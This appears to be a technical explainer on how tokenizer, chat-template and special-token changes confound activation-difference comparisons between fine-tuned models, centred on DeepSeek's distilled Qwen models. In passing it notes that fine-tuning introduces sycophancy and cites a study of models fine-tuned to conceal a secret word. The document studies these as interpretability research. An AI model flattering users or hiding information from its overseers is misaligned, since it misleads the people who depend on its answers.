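# Tokenizer, chat-template and special-token changes as confounds when comparing activations of fine-tuned language models

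## What an activation comparison assumes

Model diffing is the study of how further training changes the inside of a neural network. For language models, researchers usually compare a base model, trained to continue text from a huge corpus, with a fine-tuned model, which is the same network after more training on a smaller, more specialized set of examples. They run the same text through both and compare the vectors, or activations, that the two models compute. The comparison can mislead when the fine-tuned model also has a new input format, with different markers around the user's message, a different default instruction at the top, or different learned vectors for some tokens. Part of the measured difference then comes from the input format, and a researcher may mistake it for an effect of the training under study.

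*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018 and compares it to software review, where engineers read only what has changed since the last version. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) adds that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so its changes should be limited in scope and easier to interpret than a whole model. Fine-tuning also introduces a number of problematic behaviours, such as sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

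### From text to the next token

A tokenizer is a program that cuts text into tokens, the units a language model works with. It might split the prompt "Where is Paris?" into the four tokens "Where", " is", " Paris" and "?". Each token has a number, its token id, and the model receives only the list of ids. For each id, the model looks up one row in a table of learned vectors. This embedding row is the model's starting vector at that position.

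The rest of the computation adds to the starting vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe a transformer (the architecture of nearly all current language models) as an embedding, a stack of blocks and an "unembedding". Each block holds an attention layer, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on one position at a time. Both read from a running total and add their results back into it. That running total is the residual stream:

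$$h^{l}(x,p) = h^{l-1}(x,p) + \text{attention}^{l}(x,p) + \text{feedforward}^{l}(x,p)$$

Here x is the token sequence, p is a position in it, l is the layer number, and $h^{0}(x,p)$ is the embedding row. After the last layer, the unembedding turns the vector at "?" into a score for each token in the vocabulary. The scores give probabilities for the next token. The model's software picks a token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. "Activation" means the residual-stream vector $h^{l}(x,p)$ unless stated otherwise.

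### Chat templates and special tokens

A chat model works the same way. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of the most widely used library for open models, stresses that a chat is still a sequence of tokens that the model continues. The chat template, a small program shipped with the tokenizer, turns the list of messages into this sequence by writing them out as one string, with markers that show who is speaking.

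Many of these markers are special tokens, which represent structure rather than ordinary text. *Key Concepts*, the documentation of Alibaba's Qwen models, calls them control tokens. Qwen has control tokens for the end of a document and for the start and end of a turn, but none for the beginning of a sequence. In Qwen's format, the question about Paris becomes a start-of-turn marker, the word "user", a line break, the four tokens of the question and an end-of-turn marker. The word "user" and the line break are ordinary tokens, but they count as template tokens, like the markers, because the template adds them. "Where", " is", " Paris" and "?" are content tokens.

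The template can end the sequence with a generation prompt, a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. In Qwen's case these are another start-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" and a line break. Hugging Face warns that without them a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The sequence may also begin with a system prompt, which gives general instructions before the user's first message. Some templates insert a default system prompt if the developer supplies none.

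Two models with the same parent can have quite different chat templates. Hugging Face's documentation gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models that both descend from Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct has bracketed instruction marks around each user message, while Zephyr-7B has a role marker in front of each turn. According to the documentation, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. A researcher therefore can't give both models the same input and also give each the input that suits it best.

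### The activation difference

Call the earlier model A and the later one B. The activation difference at layer l and position p is

$$\Delta^{l}(x,p) = h_B^{l}(x,p) - h_A^{l}(x,p)$$

The formula uses the same x and p for both models. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) starts from a more general expression, $h_B(x_B, p_B) - h_A(x_A, p_A)$, in which each model has its own input and position. It then gets the simple form by giving both models the same input. The simple form therefore assumes that x and p mean the same thing for both models, and computing the difference does not test that assumption.

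The first problem is that token positions no longer match. The table below shows the question about Paris, without the system turn, in Qwen's format and in the format of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a group of reasoning models that DeepSeek built on Qwen models.

| Position | Qwen format | DeepSeek distilled format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-turn marker | beginning-of-sequence marker |
| 2 | "user" | user marker |
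| 3 | line break | "Where" |
| 4 | "Where" | " is" |
| 5 | " is" | " Paris" |
| 6 | " Paris" | "?" |
| 7 | "?" | assistant marker |
| 8 | end-of-turn marker | opening think tag |

Subtracting the vectors at position 5 gives a result that has the right length and looks like any other activation difference, but it compares " is" with " Paris". Mismatched token ids can also go unnoticed, because if two tokenizers assign the same id to different tokens, each model still looks up an embedding row for that id without an error.

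Even when the positions line up, the same token may have a learned use in only one of the models. *Open source replication of Anthropic's crosscoder paper* compares the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma-2 2B, and its authors found that the official chat template often broke the base model. They decided against using the template for the chat model alone, because the two models would then have had different prefix tokens, and gave both models plain "User:" and "Assistant:" labels instead. They were not sure that this was principled, since some features of the chat model may fire mostly on the special tokens they had removed. Their worry is fair, because a neutral format can hide some of the effects of training.

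The subtraction also needs the two models to share a coordinate system. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Vectors from two unrelated models would therefore have no common axes, even if they had the same length. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights, so researchers expect the axes to stay roughly in place. The sizes also match in the running example. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B keeps the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B and its vectors of 3,584 numbers. But according to DeepSeek's model card, its parent is the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so someone who subtracts the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B is comparing it with a related model rather than its direct parent.

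Training can have a small effect on activations, which makes these confounds matter more. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how far activations moved in 20 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained to conceal a secret word, with the template and system prompt held fixed. They rescaled every vector to the same length and expressed the shift in squared distance as a multiple of the typical spread between neutral prompts in the original model. The median shift was 0.088 on neutral prompts and 0.300 on prompts about the secret-word game. A modest change of format could produce a shift of similar size. These were light fine-tunes, though, and distillation on 800,000 examples, the number *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* mentions for the DeepSeek models, probably moves activations further.

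### What researchers do with the differences

Researchers average activation differences over many texts, translate them into words, or add them back into a model to see how its output changes. They also train crosscoders, which are sparse dictionaries trained on the activations of two models at once, to find features (directions that tend to represent one concept) that both models share or only one has.

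*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that average activation differences can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. The method takes 10,000 samples of ordinary text, computes the activation difference at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each, and averages it separately at each position. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the tokens recovered from the averages included "stocks" and "investments", although the text was unrelated to finance. An automated investigator with access to such results identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. The method relies on the start of the sequence, where a chat has its template tokens and system prompt.

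In a crosscoder the assumption about x is part of the equations. For a string x, as Minder and colleagues set it out, the crosscoder computes one list of feature strengths $f_j(x)$ and rebuilds both models' activations from it:

$$h_A(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{A} + b^{A}, \qquad h_B(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{B} + b^{B}$$

Each feature j has one direction $d_j$ per model, and b is a constant vector. If A's direction shrinks to nearly zero length while B's stays long, the feature counts as specific to B. If B's input contains a marker that A's input lacks, a feature for that marker would help reconstruct only B's activations and could be mistaken for something B had learned. When Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, only four to five thousand features out of a million were specific to each model, so a modest number of format features could distort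 the count.

Some methods avoid the problem by never giving the models any input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes one, Watch the Weights, which subtracts the two models' weights layer by layer and extracts the directions along which they differ most. However, these directions have no associated text, and the method does not map them to tokens.

### Why a change at the start reaches everything after it

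The models in question use causal attention: at position p, an attention layer can draw on p itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones. For one attention head (a layer has many, working side by side) the output at p is

$$\text{head}(p) = W_O \sum_{j \le p} A_{pj}\, W_V\, h_j$$

where $h_j$ is the vector at position j, $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, and the weights $A_{pj}$ are positive and sum to one. A new token near the start changes this sum in two ways. It contributes a term of its own, and it takes a share of the attention that the other tokens would have had. In the next layer the vectors at those other positions are already different, so the change builds on itself. Only $h^{0}$ escapes, since an embedding row depends on nothing but the token id.

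A changed prefix can therefore alter the activation at every later position, even where the tokens are identical. DeepSeek's beginning-of-sequence marker precedes the whole question about Paris, and Qwen's format has no such token. Researchers also introduce such changes by accident. Hugging Face warns that some tokenizers add their special tokens a second time if one first formats a chat as text with its template and then tokenizes it.

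Changing a suffix cannot alter earlier activations, so an extra marker after the question leaves the vectors at "Where", " is", " Paris" and "?" unchanged. Likewise, the activation at each position before the user's text is the same whatever the user asks, as long as the template and system prompt stay fixed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues call these prefix positions. They discard these positions when studying how a model represents a particular word in the prompt, but use them in model diffing as a readout that does not depend on the choice of prompt.

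### Three changes that often arrive together

Three format changes matter most for reasoning models. Adding think tags, which mark the start and end of a model's reasoning, puts extra tokens before the answer. Altering the system-prompt template changes or removes the default instructions before the user's message, which changes the context available to every later position. Altering embedding rows gives a token a different initial vector, even when both models receive the same token IDs.

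Reasoning-distilled models often have all three because developers make them by fine-tuning a smaller model on text that a larger one has written. The larger model's transcripts separate working from answer, so the smaller model needs think tags. Developers often also copy the larger model's conversation format, including its role markers and treatment of system prompts. If the smaller model's tokenizer has no tokens for these markers, the developer has to find ids and embedding rows for them, and training can then change those rows. Common software makes it easy to copy the format. A function in Hugging Face's *Chat template utilities* copies the chat template from another tokenizer and updates the model and its tokenizer together.

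DeepSeek's distilled models fit this description closely. DeepSeek states on the model card, "We slightly change their configs and tokenizers." It also advises users to put all instructions in the user's message and avoid a system prompt, advice that NVIDIA repeats on its page for the Llama-based 8B model. On its page for the Qwen-based 7B model, NVIDIA also passes on a recommendation to make every response begin with the opening think tag. The chat template can do this by ending the generation prompt with the tag, as *Beyond Imitation* (2026) documents for the 1.5B model. In the later Qwen3 models, the generation prompt stops before the tag and the model writes it in thinking mode, so the tag is part of the response instead of the prompt.

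## Listing what changed in the tokenizer, template and embeddings

DeepSeek does not list its changes to the distilled models' tokenizers on the model card, but a researcher can find them by comparing a few small files that developers publish with the weights. As an answer in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* explains, tokenizer.json holds the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text, while tokenizer_config.json specifies which tokens Hugging Face's Transformers library uses to begin, end and pad a sequence. In DeepSeek's repositories, tokenizer_config.json also contains the chat template. A third file, config.json, describes the model itself, including the number of rows in its embedding table.

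The eight checks below cover the changes that matter for activations. A researcher should run each check on both models with the same messages and look at the final token ids as well as the rendered text, because text that looks right can still produce the wrong ids.

1. **Id-to-string maps.** Print every added token with its id for both models and list the ids whose strings differ. Encode some ordinary text with both tokenizers too, and compare the embedding tables. This catches reused ids and differences in how the tokenizers split plain text.
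2. **Beginning-of-sequence token.** Count how often it occurs in the final list of ids. The count should be zero or one, depending on the model. This catches a missing token and a doubled one.
3. **Default system prompt.** Render a chat that has no system message. Any instructions in the output came from the template.
4. **Role markers.** Render a conversation of several turns and label each token that the template added. This catches missing end-of-turn markers, extra line breaks and markers that the tokenizer breaks into pieces.
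5. **Generation prompt.** Render the same chat with and without it, and compare the endings. This catches a think tag that the template supplies on the model's behalf.
6. **Earlier reasoning.** Put an unusual word between the think tags of a past assistant message, then search for it in the rendered text. If the word is missing, the template has deleted the reasoning.
7. **Template options.** Read the template for variables that the caller can set, and render the chat under each setting. This catches thinking switches and inserted dates.
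8. **File revision.** Record the commit hash (the identifier of one saved version) of each repository, and the version of the software that loaded it. This catches templates that changed after release and copies that never received the change.

### The ids that DeepSeek renamed

The first check already finds a lot in the running example. The table gives each token's name without its brackets.

| Token id | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | QwQ and Qwen3 |
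|---|---|---|---|
| 151643 | endoftext | end-of-sentence | endoftext |
| 151644 | im_start (start of turn) | User | im_start |
| 151645 | im_end (end of turn) | Assistant | im_end |
| 151646 | object_ref_start | begin-of-sentence | object_ref_start |
| 151647 | object_ref_end | EOT | object_ref_end |
| 151648 | box_start | opening think tag | box_start |
| 151649 | box_end | closing think tag | box_end |
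| 151650–151664 | vision, tool and code tokens | same as Qwen2.5 | same as Qwen2.5 |
| 151665–151666 | none | none | tool-response tags |
| 151667 | none | none | opening think tag |
| 151668 | none | none | closing think tag |

The Qwen2.5 names match a token list in Hugging Face's *Delete folder huggingface with huggingface_hub*. The DeepSeek names come from a copy of the distilled 1.5B model's tokenizer files in Hugging Face's *Upload 5 files*, a repository for an adapter (a small set of extra weights) trained on that model. A converted copy of the 32B model, in Hugging Face's *Upload folder using huggingface_hub*, has the same names for ids 151643 to 151646. But copies can differ from their originals, and Hugging Face's *Update tokenizer_config.json to match Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* corrects a Qwen copy whose template and settings no longer matched the official file. Before an experiment,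 a researcher should therefore print the ids again from DeepSeek's own repository.

DeepSeek did not have to reuse these ids. Qwen2.5-7B's embedding table has 152,064 rows, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. The last named token has id 151664, which leaves 399 rows without a token. Alibaba used four of these spare ids for its earlier reasoning model, QwQ, according to QwQ's token list on Hugging Face. QwQ's think tags therefore have new ids, and box_start and box_end keep their old ones.

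As a result, giving the two models the same string or the same ids does not give them the same input. DeepSeek's tokenizer encodes the string for an opening think tag as one token, while Qwen2.5's has no such token and splits the string into ordinary pieces. The id 151644 marks the start of a turn in Qwen2.5 but is a user marker in the distilled model.

The table also doesn't apply to every model with similar markers. In Hugging Face's *tokenizer config*, 151643 is begin-of-sentence, 151645 is end-of-sentence, and im_start is still 151644. A script with DeepSeek's ids hard-coded would run on that model without an error but look for the wrong tokens. Even a model's own files can be inconsistent. The config.json of the distilled 1.5B model still gives 151643 as the beginning-of-sequence id, although its tokenizer uses 151646 for the beginning and 151643 for the end. It's safer to read the id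 from the tokenizer.

Training can change a token's embedding row without changing the token's name, so comparing names will miss some changes. To find them, a researcher has to load both models' weights, subtract one input embedding table from the other, and sort the rows by the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B has a separate unembedding table, so the researcher should make sure to compare the input tables. For the renamed ids, the size of the change gives a first idea of how far each row has moved from its old use, which affects how it shifts activations.

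### Tokens that the software does not call special

Many analysis scripts remove template tokens by asking the library for its list of special tokens. The lists for these two model families leave out different tokens. The answer in *How to understand the special tokens?* distinguishes two meanings of "special". First, each added token in tokenizer.json has a true-or-false flag that controls whether the software drops it when turning ids back into text. Second, the Transformers library builds its own list, all_special_tokens, from the tokens that the configuration names for particular jobs. For the Qwen-type tokenizer in the thread, this list has 13 of the 26 added tokens, including im_start and im_end but not endoftext or either think tag.

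In the copied DeepSeek file, the configuration names only the beginning, end and padding tokens. The flag is false for User, Assistant and both think tags. Masking everything in all_special_tokens removes Qwen's turn markers but keeps DeepSeek's, so an average over "content" positions would include User and Assistant markers only for DeepSeek. Labelling the template tokens by hand, as in the fourth check, avoids this.

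DeepSeek writes its special-token markers with a full-width vertical bar (｜) instead of the ordinary keyboard one (|). A marker typed with the ordinary bar looks almost identical, but the tokenizer does not recognize it and splits it into several tokens. Copying the marker from the tokenizer file is more reliable than typing it.

### DeepSeek's reason, and the parent models

In *Why change the configuration of the tokenizer?*, a user named Lingrui pointed out to DeepSeek that the distilled tokenizer had replaced ids that Qwen2.5-Instruct had already learned to use. Lingrui worried that their old meanings might hurt performance or make it harder to teach the model new abilities. DeepSeek replied that "these tokens from Qwen are reserved for multimodal models" and that it had replaced them for the reasoning model.

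This is true of only some of the ids. The object_ref and box tokens, at 151646 to 151649, do belong to models that handle images, and a text-only model would have little use for them. DeepSeek reassigned those four ids to begin-of-sentence, EOT and the two think tags. But Qwen used 151644 and 151645 to open and close every chat turn, and 151643 to mark the end of a document. DeepSeek's answer therefore explains four of the seven changes. It does not explain why the company gave the ids of Qwen's turn markers to its own User and Assistant markers.

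How much the old meanings matter also depends on the parent. Lingrui compared the distilled models with Qwen2.5-Instruct, but DeepSeek did not start from the instruction-tuned models when it made its Qwen-based ones. Its model card gives the following parents:

| Distilled model | Parent |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
| Qwen 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen2.5-14B |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen2.5-32B |
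| Llama 8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Llama 70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct |

NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-32b* also describes the 32B model as a distilled version of Qwen 2.5 32B. Only the Llama 70B model has a parent that Meta had already tuned for chat. The others descend from base models, whose training data may have contained far fewer chat markers than an instruction-tuned model's, or hardly any. Subtracting the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from those of the distilled 7B model therefore mixes the effects of DeepSeek's training, Alibaba's instruction tuning, the mathematics training and the change of format.

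### What the templates write around a message

The next three checks concern the tokens around the user's text. Qwen2.5's configuration leaves the beginning-of-sequence token field empty. If the caller gives no system message, the template inserts this one: "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." Default system prompts are common, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), because they help a model answer questions such as "Who are you?". QwQ and Qwen3 have no default system prompt, so the same list of messages can give two generations of Qwen models different instructions.

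The distilled models' template starts with the begin-of-sentence token and inserts no default instructions. If the caller supplies a system message, the template writes its text directly after that token, with no role marker or line break. Qwen2.5 puts the same text in a system turn with markers at both ends. Giving both models the same system prompt therefore removes the difference in wording but not in format.

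DeepSeek's own models also differ in how their templates handle multiple system messages. The copied template stores each system message in the same variable, so only the last one remains. The template of the full DeepSeek-R1 model joins them with blank lines instead. With the copied template, a researcher who puts general instructions in one system message and the task in a later one could lose the general instructions without noticing.

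Qwen's format puts an end marker after every turn. The distilled format closes assistant turns with the end-of-sentence token, but user turns have only an opening marker, and the user's text runs until the next Assistant marker. A researcher who wants to compare activations at the end of the user's turn therefore has no token in the distilled model that matches Qwen's end marker.

The copied template also contains markers for tool calls, such as one that begins a list of calls, but the tokenizer file has no added tokens for them, so the tokenizer must split each marker into ordinary tokens. This won't matter for plain questions, but it would add many template tokens to a comparison of models that use tools.

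### Duplicate markers and missing spaces

The distilled model's chat template inserts a begin-of-sentence token, and the copied configuration also sets the tokenizer to add one. A researcher who renders a chat as a string before tokenizing it can therefore end up with two, a mistake Hugging Face warns about. Qwen2.5 has no such token, so the mistake shifts token positions only in the distilled model.

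To fix this, the researcher can pass add_special_tokens=False when tokenizing a string that the template has already rendered. Hugging Face's *Tokenization in Transformers v5* (2025) does this in its worked example, as does the DeepSeek-V3.2 code in vLLM's *deepseek v32* (vLLM is a program for running language models on servers). Alternatively, the researcher can have the template function return token ids directly. With either method, one line of code can count how many times id 151646 appears in the final list.

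A newer software problem can change the content tokens. A user of the distilled 7B model reported on DeepSeek's model page that Transformers 5.7.0 loaded its tokenizer as a Llama tokenizer, because DeepSeek's configuration names that class. When the user encoded a sentence that began with two line breaks and "Hello! I'm DeepSeek-R1", the line breaks and every space were lost, and decoding the tokens gave text that began "Hello!I'mDeepSeek-R1". The beginning-of-sequence token was also missing, which is a good reason to count the tokens instead of trusting a setting.

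According to a patch for a benchmarking tool on GitHub, the fault comes from version 5 of the library. When a model specifies the Llama class, this version discards the pre-tokenizer in tokenizer.json and builds a new one. The pre-tokenizer is the stage that first cuts text into chunks. DeepSeek's models specify the Llama class but need a different pre-tokenizer. In an example from the patch's explanation, a prompt counted as 7,000 tokens in one program and about 35,000 in another because only one had corrected the fault. The description of a tokenizer package on PyPI (2025), the public index of Python software, gives much the same diagnosis.

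This could distort activation differences more than a doubled marker would. Qwen2.5 would receive normal English while the distilled model received words run together, and the researcher might mistake the resulting difference for an effect of reasoning training. The user fixed the problem by loading the files explicitly with Qwen's tokenizer class. A simple test is to encode a paragraph with spaces and line breaks, decode it, and compare the result with the original. The researcher should also confirm that both tokenizers give the same ids for ordinary text, since DeepSeek's changes to the added tokens should not change how plain English is split.

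### A template that changed after release

In the copied tokenizer file, the generation prompt consists of the Assistant marker alone, so the model has to write the opening think tag itself. DeepSeek's *Update README.md* reports that R1-series models tend to skip thinking on some queries by writing an empty pair of think tags, and that this can harm their performance.

DeepSeek later changed the template so that the generation prompt ends with an opening think tag, but earlier copies did not receive the change. One such copy was a compressed version of the distilled Llama 70B model, published by the company Neural Magic. In *Update tokenizer_config.json*, the user erichartford asked Neural Magic to restore DeepSeek's official template, writing that without the tag the model often skipped its thinking or mixed it into the answer. Neural Magic replied that it had copied the model on release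 day and missed the update, and it promised to correct all of its compressed versions.

The new template put the response's opening tag in the prompt, so the model no longer wrote it. Another user, robinxw, proposed a change to the distilled 7B model's template in *Update tokenizer_config.json* on 9 February 2025 because responses now lacked the tag. Two people who run different revisions of the model can therefore save responses that start with different tokens, and can find different tokens at the last position of the prompt.

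DeepSeek changed the tokenizer settings more than once. Hugging Face's *Commit History* for one of its R1 repositories shows three updates to tokenizer_config.json after the release, and the version list in Protect AI's *deepseek-ai / DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B* shows three for the 7B model. The vocabulary seems to have changed less, since an early 2025 snapshot of the *Commit History* for the 32B model's tokenizer.json shows only the original upload. A copy may therefore have the correct token ids but an outdated chat template, and a researcher who checks only the ids would miss the difference.

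Loading functions in the Transformers library accept a revision argument, which a researcher can set to a commit hash to pin the version. Saving the rendered prompts and their token ids with the activations also helps, because anyone can then see what the model received even if the template later changes. This advice applies to many models besides DeepSeek's. Palo Alto Networks' record of changes to Google's Gemma 4 lists several repairs to its chat template in 2026, one of which concerned preserving reasoning.

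### When the template deletes the reasoning

A researcher who studies reasoning might put complete responses back into the list of messages as assistant turns, then render the conversation to record activations. With the distilled models, this can remove the reasoning. If a past assistant message contains a closing think tag, the copied template splits the message at that tag and keeps only the last part.

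Suppose the model answers the question about Paris with an opening think tag, the sentence "The user wants a location", a closing think tag and the answer "Paris is in France." The rendered turn contains only the Assistant marker, the answer and the end-of-sentence token. The template removes the reasoning and both tags without raising an error, and the result looks like a normal chat. Qwen2.5's template has no such step and would keep the reasoning as ordinary text, so the two models would receive different inputs from the same list of messages.

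If a response reached its length limit before the model closed its reasoning, the template finds no closing tag and keeps everything. In a collection of transcripts, the template can remove the reasoning from all the finished responses but keep it in these truncated ones. If an answer mentions the closing tag, perhaps because the user asked about the format, the template also deletes the part of the answer before that mention.

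A researcher can keep the reasoning by rendering the conversation only up to the generation prompt and then appending the token ids that the model produced. This also avoids any change from decoding and re-encoding the response. The prompt and the response should come from the same template revision. The newer template puts the opening tag in the prompt, so the reasoning has no opening tag if a new response is attached to an old prompt, and two if an old response is attached to a new prompt.

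Deleting past reasoning makes sense in ordinary use, because the model no longer needs it and it takes up space. Qwen3's template uses a more elaborate rule. According to Hugging Face, it searches backwards for the latest user message that isn't a tool result, keeps the reasoning in assistant messages after that point, and removes it from earlier ones. This lets the model keep its plan during a series of tool calls without carrying over reasoning from old tasks.

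Adding a message to a conversation can therefore change the text before it. If a conversation ends with an assistant's response, Qwen3's template keeps that response's reasoning. If the researcher adds a follow-up question from the user, the template deletes the reasoning. Under causal attention, a later question cannot affect the activations at the assistant's answer, so any difference there would come from the deletion. DeepSeek's copied template removes the reasoning in both cases, so the content given to Qwen3 and a distilled model would match only when the follow-up question is included.

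### Options and dates

Qwen3's template also has a switch called enable_thinking. When it is set to false, the template ends the generation prompt with an empty pair of think tags and blank lines, and the model goes straight to its answer. When it is true, the template leaves out the pair. QwQ's template has no such switch, and its generation prompt always ends with an opening think tag and a line break. If a report on Qwen3 gives only the model's name and the user's question, readers can't tell how the prompt ended.

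Some options are not in the template file. For DeepSeek-V3.2, vLLM passes two settings, thinking_mode and drop_thinking, to a Python function that builds the prompt. A researcher who reads only tokenizer_config.json would not find them, so the check has to include the code that prepares the input.

The chat templates of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 instruction-tuned models begin the system turn by stating the model's knowledge cutoff and the current date, even if the caller supplies no system message. Llama 3.1 gives the date as 26 July 2024 unless the caller sets another. Llama 3.2 takes it from the computer's clock where the software allows, so runs on different days can produce different activations from the same weights and question.

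The date preamble matters for the Llama-based distilled models too, because they use DeepSeek's format, which has no date. When each model uses its own format, a comparison with an instruction-tuned Llama model has the preamble only in the instruction-tuned model's input. Setting date_string, the variable that holds the date, to a fixed value makes the runs repeatable but does not remove this difference.

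## How think tags and system prompts shift activations

The tokenizer and template files show which tokens differ between two formats, but not how those tokens affect activations. An extra template token can shift the positions of later tokens, so a researcher who selects activations by position may compare the wrong ones. It can also change the activations of the correct token by changing the context that token attends to.

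### One question in three formats

The tables below show the question "Where is Paris?" in Qwen2.5-Instruct's format and in the distilled models' format before and after DeepSeek revised their template. The caller gives no system message, so Qwen2.5's template inserts its default one. The first table lists token positions from the start of the prompt.

| Position | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Distilled, first template | Distilled, second template |
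|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start-of-turn marker | begin-of-sentence marker | begin-of-sentence marker |
| 2 | "system" | user marker | user marker |
| 3 | line break | "Where" | "Where" |
| 4 | "You" | " is" | " is" |
| 5 | " are" | " Paris" | " Paris" |
| 6 | more of the system prompt | "?" | "?" |
| 7 | more of the system prompt | assistant marker | assistant marker |
| 8 | more of the system prompt | none | opening think tag |
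| 9 | more of the system prompt | none | line break |

At position 5, Qwen2.5 has the second word of its system prompt and the distilled model has the last word of the question. Code that counts from zero would take the sixth token at index 5, but this only swaps one mismatch for another: more of the system prompt against the question mark. Writing E for a model's embedding table, the difference at position 5 starts out as

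$$\Delta^{0} = E_B[\text{" Paris"}] - E_A[\text{" are"}]$$

This would be far from zero even if the two models had identical weights.

Many researchers count from the end instead, because the question and the generation prompt are there. The same three prompts then look like this:

| Position | Qwen2.5-Instruct | Distilled, first template | Distilled, second template |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | line break | assistant marker | line break |
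| −2 | "assistant" | "?" | opening think tag |
| −3 | start-of-turn marker | " Paris" | assistant marker |
| −4 | line break | " is" | "?" |
| −5 | end-of-turn marker | "Where" | " Paris" |
| −6 | "?" | user marker | " is" |

With the second template, both models have a line break at −1, but Qwen2.5's comes just before an answer and the distilled model's comes just before reasoning. A script that checks whether the token ids agree would not detect this difference.

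The second template's ending appears in DeepSeek's configuration file for the full R1 model. The Qwen-based 32B model's file had it too, as shown by a Chinese forum post, *vllm添加DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B不返回思考的解决方案*, that advises users to delete the final think tag and line break so that vLLM returns the reasoning. Users who do this restore the first template's ending without changing the model's name.

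Even within one model, reading activations one template token later can greatly change the result. Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations as in word analogies ("king" minus "man" plus "woman") and used a second model to describe the resulting vector in words. When they took the vectors from the start-of-turn marker after the user's message, 54% of the descriptions for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named the right answer. When they took them from the role name, one token later, no description named it for any of the four models they tested. At the line break after that, the answer reappeared only for Llama-3.3-70B, in 87% of descriptions. The test shows only what the describing model could read from a vector, not everything the vector contains. Still, a researcher who compares position −1 in one model with position −2 in another could find a large difference that training did not cause.

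### How earlier text reaches the question

Suppose the researcher has matched the tokens correctly and compares " Paris" with " Paris". The two activations can still differ because the models have read different text before the question. To see how, split an attention head's output at position p into a part from the prefix and a part from the question's own tokens:

$$\text{head}(p) = \alpha\, u_{\text{prefix}} + (1-\alpha)\, u_{\text{question}}$$

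Here α is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, and each u is the weighted average of what the tokens in that part contribute. Now give the same weights the same question after a different prefix, and mark the new values with a dash. In the first layer, the head's output changes by

$$\alpha' u'_{\text{prefix}} - \alpha\, u_{\text{prefix}} + (\alpha - \alpha')\, u_{\text{question}}$$

The first two terms replace the old prefix's contribution with the new one's. The last term changes the weight on the question's tokens. If a head gives 20% of its attention to a short prefix and 60% to a long one, the question's share falls from 80% to 40%. The average $u_{\text{question}}$ stays the same in the first layer, because the question's tokens have the same embedding rows and the same distances from each other, but it changes in later layers.

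Qwen2.5's default system prompt changes the input's meaning as well as its length. It names the model, its maker and its role as a helpful assistant, and every later position can attend to those words. The distilled models' format has no comparable text. Features for Alibaba, or for an AI's identity, might therefore be active on the question's tokens only in Qwen2.5. A researcher could easily conclude that distillation had weakened these features, even though the distilled model never received the text that activates them.

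Passing an empty system message to Qwen2.5 removes the default sentences but leaves an empty system turn, with its markers, the word "system" and its line breaks. This happens because the copy of the template on Hugging Face checks only whether the first message has the system role, not whether it contains any text. No list of messages makes this template leave out the system turn, whereas the distilled model's template adds nothing for an empty system message. A researcher who wants Qwen2.5 to start directly with the user's turn has to edit the template or assemble the token ids by hand, and the model then receives a format that its own template never produces.

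Leaving template positions out of the analysis doesn't remove their influence on later activations either. Llama's template adds a date before the system prompt, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues excluded the date tokens so that the system-prompt positions would line up across model families. This was reasonable because they only subtracted models of the same family from each other. But Llama still processes the date, so excluding its tokens from the analysis would not remove the mismatch between an instruction-tuned Llama model and a distilled one.

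### What relative position encoding protects

A longer prefix also moves the question to later positions, but this mostly doesn't matter for Qwen models, because their rotary position encoding makes attention depend on the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions.

An attention head compares a query vector q, computed at the current position p, with a key vector k, computed at an earlier position j. The higher their dot product, the more attention j receives. With rotary encoding, the model first rotates each vector by angles proportional to its position. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position p, then

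$$(R_p\, q) \cdot (R_j\, k) = q \cdot (R_{j-p}\, k)$$

so only the distance j − p remains. In all three formats " Paris" comes two tokens after "Where". Given the same vectors at those two tokens, a head computes the same score for the pair whether the question starts at position 3 or after a long system prompt. Shifting a whole passage along the sequence is therefore harmless in itself.

Even when rotary encoding leaves the attention scores between the original tokens unchanged, an added system prompt takes some of the attention weight from those tokens, and its content can still change their activations.

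Distances that cross template tokens also change between formats. The last position of the prompt is five tokens after the question mark in Qwen2.5's format, one in the first distilled format and three in the second. An attention head that moves information from the question to the last position therefore does so over a different distance in each format. The distance from the question to the first token changes too.

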